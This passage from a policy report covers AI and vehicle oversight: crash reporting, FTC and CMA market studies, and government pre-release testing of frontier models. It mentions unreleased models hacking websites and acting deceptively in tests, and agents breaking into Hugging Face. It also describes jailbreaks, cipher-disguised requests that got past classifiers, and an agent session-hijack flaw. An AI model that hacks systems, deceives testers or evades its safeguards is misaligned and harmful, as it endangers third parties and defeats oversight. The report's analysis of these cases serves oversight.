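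Consumer Reports (2026), the product-testing organisation, supported the order but wanted it to go further. It objected to letting companies withhold the narrative of a crash on a public road. It also pointed out that a company's duty to report a crash begins only when it has notice of the crash, so a company that collects less crash data has less to report. Ford, for example, gathered data from cars using its BlueCruise system to evaluate it, but had not designed these data-collection programs to transmit crash data. It learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia after a month, when federal investigators called.

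Consumer Reports wants companies to be required to identify crashes whenever they are technically able to. The alliance thinks the definition of notice is already too broad. Both complaints can be right, because a carmaker may have to sift through thousands of irrelevant claims and still miss a fatal crash that its cars could have reported automatically. AAMVA, the association of state motor vehicle administrators, called the order the only current structured, mandatory source of such data. NHTSA kept the order unchanged and in May 2026 asked OMB to extend it for three years.

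### Crash counts without mileage

NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. Without the mileage, a raw count of crashes can rank two companies in the wrong order, as these invented figures show:

| | Crashes reported | Miles driven | Crashes per million miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company A | 40 | 100 million | 0.4 |
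| Company B | 10 | 5 million | 2 |

Company A has four times as many crashes as Company B, but B's crash rate is five times as high as A's. Someone reading only the public data file would probably think A was more dangerous.

Adjusting for mileage would solve only part of the problem. A car that sends crash data to its maker produces a report soon after the impact, while the maker of a simpler car may never hear about the crash. If Company A learned of only one crash in four, its true total would be 160 and its rate 1.6 per million miles, much closer to B's. A fair comparison would also need to account for where the cars drive, because motorway miles differ from city miles.

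Without mileage figures, NHTSA can use the reports to spot a particular crash, or several similar ones, but not to determine whether one company's cars are safer than another's. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation cites the missing mileage as a reason to doubt that the data are useful, but it is a better reason for NHTSA to request the mileage.

### Investigations and recalls

On its form, OMB asks agencies how they have actually used the information. NHTSA describes how it uses the reports to look for defects, but gives no number of investigations or recalls. Public records provide only a minimum count, because NHTSA often relies on several sources at once.

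The clearest case began in October 2024, when NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system, after finding four crashes reported under the order that happened in sun glare, fog or dust. NHTSA has since upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis. In its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), it asks Tesla for more data on whether the system detects poor visibility and warns the driver in time.

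Reports under the order also contributed to an investigation of Waymo, the robotaxi company, over collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles, and to Waymo's recall of the software in 1,212 vehicles in May 2025. The reports contributed to a third investigation, into whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving breaks traffic laws. That investigation drew on 62 complaints as well as media and crash reports, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Gets 5-Week Extension in Probe of Full Self-Driving Traffic Violations* (2026).

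The largest recall in this field is harder to credit to the order. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the checks on whether drivers using its Autopilot system were paying attention. NHTSA opened the investigation behind the recall in August 2021, soon after it issued the order, but it did so because of crashes dating back to 2018. Reports filed under the order added to the evidence later.

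Follow-up can also be slow. NHTSA sent Tesla its questions about traffic violations on December 3, 2025, with answers due on January 19. It granted a five-week extension, then extended the deadline for one question to April 13 (NHTSA, 2026). Tesla had more than four months to answer that question, and it can update the software over the air at any time.

Some hazards never reach the reporting threshold. In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. The car hit nobody, so Waymo had no crash to report under the order. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after seeing media coverage. The school district in Austin, Texas, which had cameras on its buses, then listed 19 times that school year when Waymo cars had illegally passed them.

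Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. Austin's school district continued to record violations after the update. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, opened its own inquiry into how Waymo's cars behave around the city's school buses. A software recall can reach a whole fleet within days, but the regulator still needs evidence from the road that the new version works. In this case, that evidence came mainly from the school district.

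### Cruise's incomplete report

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over, seriously injuring her.

Cruise filed its one-day report on time and later filed its ten-day update, but neither mentioned the dragging. Employees already knew about it when they filed the first report. The omission concealed the most important fact for anyone looking for a defect, because Cruise's software made the vehicle move again after a first impact that might have been unavoidable.

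California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later and recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November. The federal penalties took much longer. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for the incomplete reports. That November, it admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later.

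The $2 million in federal penalties was small compared with the more than $10 billion that Cruise had cost its owner. The state hurt Cruise far more by withdrawing its permit, which it did within weeks. But NHTSA's settlement also required Cruise to report how many vehicles it was operating and how many miles they had travelled, which the Standing General Order does not require.

A reporting duty depends on the company's candour, though in this case the authorities could check its account against video. Reports can also arrive late. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its reports had come months after the crashes. Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

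### The ignition-switch failure

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation would rely on an older scheme called early warning reporting. Congress required it in 2000, after failures of Firestone tyres on Ford vehicles killed well over a hundred people. Manufacturers send NHTSA quarterly data on deaths, injuries, property damage, warranty claims and other possible signs of a defect. In the scheme's best-known test, NHTSA failed to identify a faulty ignition switch in General Motors cars.

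In some General Motors cars, a heavy key ring or a jolt could turn the ignition switch out of the "run" position while the car was moving. This stopped the engine and kept the airbags from inflating in a crash. General Motors began recalling the cars in February 2014, about a decade after its engineers first saw the problem, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

General Motors had failed to report the defect as the law required. But the Transportation Department's inspector general found in *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015) that NHTSA also had a good deal of warning. In a report in the agency's files on a fatal Chevrolet Cobalt crash, a state trooper identified the ignition switch as a possible reason the airbags had not inflated. NHTSA staff read the report but missed the connection. In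 2007 the agency considered investigating airbag failures in these cars and decided against it.

The pattern was harder to see because manufacturers sorted problems into 24 broad categories. None was for ignition switches, so reports of the same fault could end up under several headings. NHTSA did little to check the sorting. The inspector general also criticised the agency's statistical methods and staff training, and found that one employee did the first screening of consumer complaints.

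The Standing General Order avoids some of these faults because it covers a narrow set of technologies and requires a narrative of each crash, but people still have to read the narratives. NHTSA expects 9,574 reports a year and assumes that three-quarters of them need only 15 minutes of an analyst's time. Those quick reviews alone would take about 1,800 hours, roughly a year's work for one person, and the other quarter will take longer. If the number of cars with driver assistance keeps growing without an increase in analysts, the agency could again have evidence of a defect and not notice it.

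### The Cybercab special order

Tesla began carrying paying passengers in its Cybercab in Austin on September 3, 2026. The car has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and Tesla had certified that it met every applicable federal standard. NHTSA opened an inquiry on the day the rides began. Its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates the number of vehicles at 1,000 and says the agency will examine how far the certification depended on treating some standards as inapplicable.

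A week later the agency turned its inquiry into a legal demand. NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026), dated September 10, contains 21 requests, with answers due by September 30. A responsible officer had to swear that Tesla had searched its files diligently and that the answers were complete and correct.

Some requests are for simple facts, such as how many Cybercabs exist and where they operate. Others are about the reasoning behind the certification. Tesla must list the standards it applied, explain how it chose them, and say whether it relied on physical tests, simulations or engineering analysis for each one. Request 9 also requires any evidence that the car does *not* comply, including results Tesla regarded as invalid; otherwise the company could have sent only the tests it passed.

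In requests 5 to 7, NHTSA asks whether a person can drive the Cybercab with temporary controls attached, and whether Tesla used such controls to certify it. If so, Tesla must explain how removing them complies with a law against disabling required safety equipment. If not, it must explain how a car without a pedal meets the standard, quoted in request 19, that the brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control", according to CarScoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal*.

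Tesla could avoid this dilemma by arguing that standards written for human drivers do not apply to a car without one. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, expects this to be the core of Tesla's defence. NHTSA evidently expects it too, because in request 10 it asks Tesla to identify each standard the company considers inapplicable and give its entire basis. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also certified a car without human controls, in 2022, but changed course after a standoff of about two years, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026).

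Failing to answer fully or truthfully can cost Tesla $27,874 a day, up to a maximum of $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. News reports gave the larger figure, but a single continuing violation would take more than 13 years to reach it. If NHTSA could count each of the 21 requests as a separate violation, it would take about eight months. Falsifying or withholding information can also lead to up to 15 years in prison, which probably gives the officer who signs the affidavit a stronger reason to be careful.

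Tesla asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until October 30. Tesla's public response is one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports no substantive answer that the public can read. Companies may request confidentiality, and NHTSA's chief counsel, whose office issued the order, rules on such requests. Test data may well contain trade secrets, but Tesla's reasons for thinking that a rule about brake pedals does not apply are mostly legal argument, and it is difficult to see why all of that should be secret.

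The order did not take any Cybercabs off the road. As of October 23, NHTSA had announced no finding of a violation, and Tesla planned to deliver the first cars to customers by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026). NHTSA is rewriting its standards on brake pedals, mirrors and other equipment to suit automated vehicles, and says the existing ones remain in force until it finishes. The new rules might allow later Cybercabs to comply without a pedal, but they would not settle whether Tesla had a sound basis for certifying the cars it had already put on the road.

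## Market studies by competition and consumer authorities

Competition and consumer authorities can question several firms about how a whole market works and publish what they learn. They can do this without a triggering event, whereas NHTSA's special orders usually begin with a crash or a particular car. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) uses 6(b) orders for this purpose and has used them in two studies of AI since January 2024. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) runs similar inquiries, some of which can end in an order that dictates design.

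### The FTC's 6(b) power

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act of 1914, codified in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, lets the commission order companies to file special or annual reports on their business, conduct, practices and management. The commission can require the answers under oath, but it cannot send these orders to banks and a few other kinds of firm.

The FTC's commissioners vote to begin a study and send the orders. Staff read the answers, ask for whatever is missing and write a report. The commissioners then vote on whether to publish it. The law sets no deadline for the report. It forbids the FTC to publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information, so staff combine or anonymise many of the answers.

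The FTC cannot impose a remedy at the end of a study. If it wants to change what a company does, it has to bring a case, make a rule under another power, or persuade legislators to act.

Section 6(b) is fairly well suited to ordering frontier developers to provide information about every event in which an agent acted outside its task. The FTC might have the logs within a few months, but the public would probably see only totals and anonymous examples. To start quickly, the FTC would also have to send the order to fewer than ten companies, because orders to ten or more need White House approval. Each of its technology studies since 2020 has covered between five and nine companies.

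### Market studies and market investigations in the UK

The Enterprise Act 2002 allows the CMA to conduct two kinds of formal inquiry, market studies and market investigations. In a market study, the CMA examines whether a market works well for consumers, and it can compel firms to produce documents and answer questions. A firm that refuses risks a fine of up to 1 percent of its worldwide turnover, plus up to 5 percent of its daily turnover for each further day of delay. The CMA must publish its report within twelve months. If it wants to proceed to a market investigation, it must say so within the first six months.

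The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can open a market investigation if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that a feature of a market restricts or distorts competition. A group drawn from an independent panel then has 18 months to decide, or 24 with an extension. If the group finds harm to competition, the CMA can order firms to change their behaviour or sell part of their business, even if nobody has broken the law. Its predecessor used this power in 2009 to make the airport company BAA sell three airports. Firms can challenge the decision before a tribunal, which reviews whether it was lawful but does not decide the question afresh.

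When the CMA began reviewing foundation models in May 2023, it relied on section 5 of the Enterprise Act instead of either procedure. Section 5 gives it a general function of gathering information but no power to compel answers, so developers took part voluntarily. The CMA proposed principles for the market that September. In an April 2024 update, it described more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few large technology companies, but it could not use the review to demand the underlying contracts.

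| Inquiry | Power to compel answers | Time limit | What can follow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CMA general review (section 5) | No | None | A report, or a formal inquiry |
| CMA market study | Yes | 12 months | A report, recommendations to government, or a market investigation |
| CMA market investigation | Yes | 18 months, or 24 with an extension | Binding orders, including design rules and the sale of a business |
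| FTC 6(b) study | Yes | None | A report; any case or rule needs another power |
| FTC investigation of a suspected violation | Yes | None | A settlement or a lawsuit |

### Cloud companies and AI developers

The FTC's first 6(b) study of AI developers examined the contracts that the CMA could not demand. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to provide information about three partnerships. By the end of the study, Microsoft had invested a reported $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The FTC gave the companies 45 days to respond, but they were still supplying information in September.

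The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report published a year after the orders, found that the cloud companies held significant equity and rights to a share of revenue. Some also had consultation rights or received exclusive or preferential treatment. The developers received discounted computing power, and in exchange the cloud companies could see sensitive information, including details of models, finances and customers' usage, which they might use to build competing products.

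The developers also had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud services, an arrangement that staff call "circular spending". Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion and the developer commits $3 billion of it to that company's data centres. Three-quarters of the money then returns to the investor as revenue, and the developer is less free to move to a cheaper supplier. Such commitments were already public knowledge, but staff could read the agreements and the documents explaining the strategy behind them.

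Staff did not analyse in the report whether the partnerships harmed competition, and they warned that not every term applied to every partnership. They also anonymised some of the material, so readers cannot always tell which company agreed to which terms.

All five commissioners voted to release the report, but two objected to its final part, which listed possible effects on competition. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry's future, and told readers to skip that part or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He was right that the evidence could not establish those effects, but staff had presented them as possibilities to watch, and such a list helps an investigator decide which documents to request next.

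The CMA examined some of the same deals under merger law, which does let it compel answers. In 2024 it opened inquiries into both Anthropic partnerships and into Microsoft's deal with the developer Inflection AI. It closed all three that year because it decided that UK merger law did not cover the Anthropic deals and that the Inflection deal did not threaten competition enough to justify a longer inquiry.

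The FTC's report has had no obvious consequence either. In August 2025, seven months after its publication, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) described the report's significance as uncertain under the new administration, but credited it with revealing details that had not been public.

### The companion-chatbot study

Ferguson became the FTC's chairman in January 2025, and that September the commission opened its second AI study, on companion chatbots and particularly their effects on children and teenagers. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for harm before and after release, make money from keeping users engaged, design and approve characters, and enforce age limits.

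The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* again gave companies 45 days to respond, but by early December 2026, almost 15 months after the order, the commission had published no report. In June, Ferguson told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that companies were cooperating, that data was arriving, and that he expected to release the report "sometime next year". He said the FTC had chosen few firms so that it could publish the report before the industry changed beyond recognition.

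Ferguson said that 6(b) studies usually take about five years. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) agrees that they often take years. The FTC's recent technology studies, however, have taken somewhat less than five years.

By June 2026, before the findings were published, more than 35 states had introduced or enacted restrictions on companion chatbots, and at least seven had put specific limits on how chatbots interact with minors, according to MLex. A report in 2027 would come too late to inform those seven states' original laws, but it could lead them to amend those laws and could help Congress and the remaining states.

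A study can influence companies before the authority publishes its findings. Character Technologies announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and mentioned questions from regulators when explaining the decision. The company also faced lawsuits from bereaved parents and the prospect of new legislation, so nobody can say how much the FTC's order contributed.

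### The 2026 demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC uses a different instrument, the civil investigative demand, when it suspects that a company has broken the law. This is a kind of subpoena that can require documents, written answers and testimony. It must concern a possible violation, which the U.S. Code defines as an unfair or deceptive practice or a breach of antitrust law.

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI developers for possible harm to consumers. The inquiry had begun that summer (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The announcement came one day after technology leaders signed a voluntary accord on AI at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The inquiry also covers METR, which evaluates AI models but does not sell them (Capelouto and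 Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*).

The FTC sent demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14. Each was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The demands followed several incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or acted deceptively during tests.

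Consumer protection law does not fit these incidents well. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the immediate victim was another company, and the models were not yet on sale. The request for marketing material suggests one way the law could still apply. If a developer told customers that its safeguards were strong while its own records showed them failing, the FTC could allege deception without proving that the safeguards were badly designed. That would match the preference Ferguson described to MLex in June for established theories such as deception and false advertising.

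On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC has said it will send demands to more organisations later. It has not announced a lawsuit against Anthropic or a settlement with it.

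Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and to changes in the design of its models. This is realistic because companies often settle with the FTC by accepting a 20-year order that requires them to change their practices. Such an order would bind only the company that signed it, whereas a design mandate would normally cover the whole industry. A later commission can also undo the order. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, saying that the original complaint had unduly burdened AI innovation.

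In June, Ferguson had said of chatbots, "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement," but the FTC responded to the safety incidents by going straight to an investigation. It had good reason to hurry because models had already attacked real websites. However, evidence from an investigation normally stays confidential unless the agency brings a case, and even then only part of it becomes public. Other regulators and developers may therefore learn less from 100 pages of demands than from a modest published study.

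### How a banking inquiry produced a design rule

The UK's retail banking investigation began with questions and ended with a mandated design. The CMA opened it in November 2014, after earlier studies of current accounts and small-business banking, and published the final report in August 2016. It found that only about 3 percent of personal customers moved their current account to another bank in a year, although the average customer could save £92 a year by switching. Customers found it hard to compare accounts because an account's cost depended on how they used it, and only their existing bank had that information.

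The CMA's main remedy became known as Open Banking. In February 2017 the CMA ordered the nine largest providers in Great Britain and Northern Ireland to adopt common application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data or actions from another. With a customer's consent, a budgeting app or a rival bank could then read their transactions directly. Many apps had previously asked customers for their banking passwords and copied the information from the screen.

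A performance standard would probably have worked less well, because the benefit came from having one design. If the CMA had only told each bank to make data available securely, the result might have been nine incompatible systems, and every small app would have needed to connect to all of them. The CMA made the banks pay for a separate body to develop the technical specification, rather than having its own officials write it. The body worked under a trustee whose appointment needed the CMA's approval, and it could update the specification without a new market investigation.

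The interfaces were due in January 2018, a little over three years after the investigation began. Five of the nine banks needed more time, and in January 2023 the CMA could confirm only that the six largest had completed the programme. By July 2025 Open Banking had more than 15 million users. Many use it for payments, budgeting or accounting, but switching is still uncommon, so the remedy has helped new services more than it has solved the problem that prompted it. These results are not all due to the CMA, because an EU directive also required banks to open up access at about the same time, though it did not prescribe a single standard.

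Banks met Coglianese and Lazer's test for a design mandate because they all held similar records that changed little from year to year. An agreed format for reporting agent incidents might have the same advantages.

### Whether studies change anything

The usual complaint about market studies is that they end in a report and nothing else. Their record is mixed:

| Inquiry | Opened | Reported | Main result |
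| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK retail banking | November 2014 | August 2016 | Order creating Open Banking |
| UK online platforms and digital advertising | July 2019 | July 2020 | Recommendations that led to a 2024 law |
| FTC, technology companies' unreported acquisitions | February 2020 | September 2021 | Evidence of gaps in merger reporting |
| FTC, social media | December 2020 | September 2024 | Recommendations to Congress and companies |
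| FTC, pharmacy middlemen | June 2022 | July 2024 and January 2025 (interim) | Evidence for a wider campaign that produced a lawsuit and legislation |
| FTC, cloud and AI partnerships | January 2024 | January 2025 | No clear result |
| FTC, companion chatbots | September 2025 | Not by early December 2026 | None yet |

The social media study best supports the complaint. The FTC asked nine companies, including Facebook, YouTube and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, how they collected and used personal data. The report appeared almost four years later, and much of it described practices from 2019 and 2020. FTC staff concluded that the companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves and recommended a comprehensive federal privacy law. Congress had failed to pass a law of this kind in 2022.

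The pharmacy study better supports the reply that studies supply material for later cases and rules. It concerned pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that negotiate drug prices for insurers and influence which drugs their plans cover. The FTC found that the three largest handled nearly 80 percent of US prescriptions and, between 2017 and 2022, took in more than $7.3 billion above the estimated cost of certain specialty generic drugs.

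In September 2024 the FTC sued the three companies over insulin prices, and in February 2026 one of them, Express Scripts, settled. Congress passed new rules on the managers' pay in Medicare the same month. But the insulin case came from a separate investigation, and Congress had been considering bills on the subject well before the study's first interim report. The study gave reformers better figures for a campaign they had already begun.

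The UK's digital advertising study is more clearly linked to later regulation. The CMA spent a year examining Google and Facebook and recommended a new regulator with power to set rules for individual dominant firms. Parliament created most of that regime in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. In October 2025, more than five years after the recommendation, the CMA made its first designation under the Act, covering Google's search business.

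Even an inquiry with the power to issue orders can end in a recommendation. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, began a market study of cloud services in October 2022 and referred the market to the CMA a year later. In July 2025, nearly three years after the study began, the CMA's inquiry group found that competition was not working well. It mainly recommended that the CMA consider investigating Amazon and Microsoft under the 2024 Act.

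Legislators can also restrict how an agency uses the information it collects. In the 1970s the FTC, under its Line of Business programme, ordered several hundred large manufacturers to report sales, costs and profits separately for each type of product. Many of the companies sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the orders in 1978. Two years later Congress allowed only designated, sworn FTC staff to examine individual firms' reports and limited the FTC to using the data for statistics. If the FTC found suspicious profits in a line of business, it would have to gather the evidence again by other means. The FTC collected figures for 1974 to 1977, published the last of them in 1985, and ended the programme.

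Speed matters less when a study checks what a reporting rule misses, as the FTC's acquisitions study did. US law requires companies to notify the government of large mergers. The FTC found 616 deals by five technology companies over about a decade that they had not needed to report. Of these, 94 were above the size threshold but did not have to be reported for other reasons. In a similar one-off study, an authority could ask AI developers how many agent incidents fell below the reporting threshold in California's SB 53.

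## Government access to AI models before release

A regulator can learn from a developer's written answers only what the developer knows. Some governments therefore also test models under model access agreements, which let a public body examine a developer's model, often before release. These agreements are formally voluntary, and no US federal law requires a developer to submit a model for testing. But in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to restrict the launch of another, so it is unclear how free developers now are to refuse.

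### How an evaluation works

In the United States, the main tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers give CAISI access to models before launch. They frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers sometimes provide staff as well; OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions while CAISI tested GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

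Specialists from other agencies can take part in the testing, and they give CAISI feedback through a task force on AI and national security. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, presumably so that evaluators can use material that most of the developer's staff are not cleared to see.

The tests focus on national security, especially whether a model would help someone attack computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon. In a typical cyber test, evaluators have the model attack deliberately vulnerable computers and record how many it breaks into and how much human help it needs.

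The developer learns the findings and can fix the problems. Officials elsewhere in government may also see the findings. The public sees only what CAISI or the developer decides to publish, which may be nothing. NIST's announcement gives the number of evaluations but doesn't name the models or report any findings.

CAISI has no evident power to block a release. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the aims of the agreements and mentions no way to delay a launch. If a test went badly and the developer still wanted to release the model, officials would need to find authority elsewhere in government to stop it.

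Testing in the last few weeks before a launch also comes too late for some hazards. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was still testing them, and an evaluation scheduled that late might not have begun by then.

### Testing without the safeguards

Commercial models refuse many dangerous requests, either because they were trained to or because classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor the conversation, block harmful requests or answers. If a tester asks such a model to write an attack program and it refuses, the tester learns something about the safeguards but very little about whether the model could have written the program.

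Evaluators want to know what a model can do without its safeguards because safeguards can fail. Users find jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past safeguards, and a thief who copied the model's weights could remove many of them. By testing a version without safeguards, evaluators can estimate the most that the model could do for an attacker. They can then test the protected version separately to see how hard its safeguards are to get past.

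If a model completes 60 of 100 attack tasks without safeguards and 2 with them, its safety depends almost entirely on the safeguards, and a jailbreak would be serious. If it completes only 3 without safeguards, a jailbreak matters much less. Testing the model only with its safeguards in place could not distinguish these two cases.

Anthropic makes the same distinction between two of its products. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and goes only to selected organisations that use it for cyber defence.

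### The US and UK agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first US agreements in August 2024 with CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, roughly two a month since the first agreements, including some of models that were still unreleased. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the expansion as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

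The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, also needs developers' agreement to get access to their models. Several leading developers endorsed government testing at a summit in November 2023, but Politico reported the following April that most had not yet given the institute a model before release. Later in 2024, the UK and US institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before launch. They published the results of both tests, cautioning each time that the testers had limited time and resources.

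The UK institute has also published findings across many models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 reported universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour, in every system the institute had tested, but they were becoming harder to find. The expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. That comparison is more useful to a legislator than NIST's total of 40 evaluations.

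Some tests have led directly to repairs. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker could have used them to take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. CAISI's attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. In the same month Anthropic said that US and UK testers had got past its classifiers, partly by disguising harmful requests in ciphers. One universal jailbreak led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of just patching them.

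These are good results, but the accounts come from the companies, which have more reason to publicise the problems they fixed than the ones they did not. Neither government has published how many evaluations led to no changes.

### The executive order of June 2

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, and the White House began work on an executive order about reviewing such models. It postponed the May 21 signing ceremony over worries about American competitiveness, then cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

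President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber abilities to decide how capable a model must be to count as one. A developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Since partners usually get a model before the public does, the government could have it for well over a month before general release.

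The threshold depends only on cyber capability. A model that was poor at hacking but very good at biology would apparently fall outside the framework, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreement.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This disclaimer is central to the later argument.

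### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on June 9. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, it received a directive from the Commerce Department to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all users.

The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government, the UK institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had already spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend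 access to Fable 5* (2026). The Amazon technique wasn't universal, and Anthropic had warned at launch that narrow jailbreaks would turn up.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out two conflicting accounts of how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic said the technique exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities. The company later reported that every model it tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

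Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, and outsiders can use most of them. The government's letter gave no details of its concern. An official also told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. If that was the real reason, the government wanted time more than a repair, and no new safeguard alone would have been enough.

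The legal basis is also uncertain. Rozenshtein thinks the department most likely relied on its export regulations, which let it impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by letter, without public comment. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The regulations treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. They fit a model's weights fairly well, but a customer who sends questions to Fable 5 over the internet never receives the weights. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog also describes the fit as strained.

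Anthropic complied with the directive and negotiated. It worked closely with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That assessment of the old safeguards is hard to reconcile with the official case against them. On June 26 the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, nineteen days after the directive.

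### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI had planned an open launch. On June 26 it instead released a preview to around 20 companies, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026).

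OpenAI complied but objected publicly. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The company described the limited preview as the strongest path to wider availability within weeks.

CAISI carried out more tests, and on July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. The general launch followed on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began. A White House official rejected that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

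### Whether this amounts to licensing

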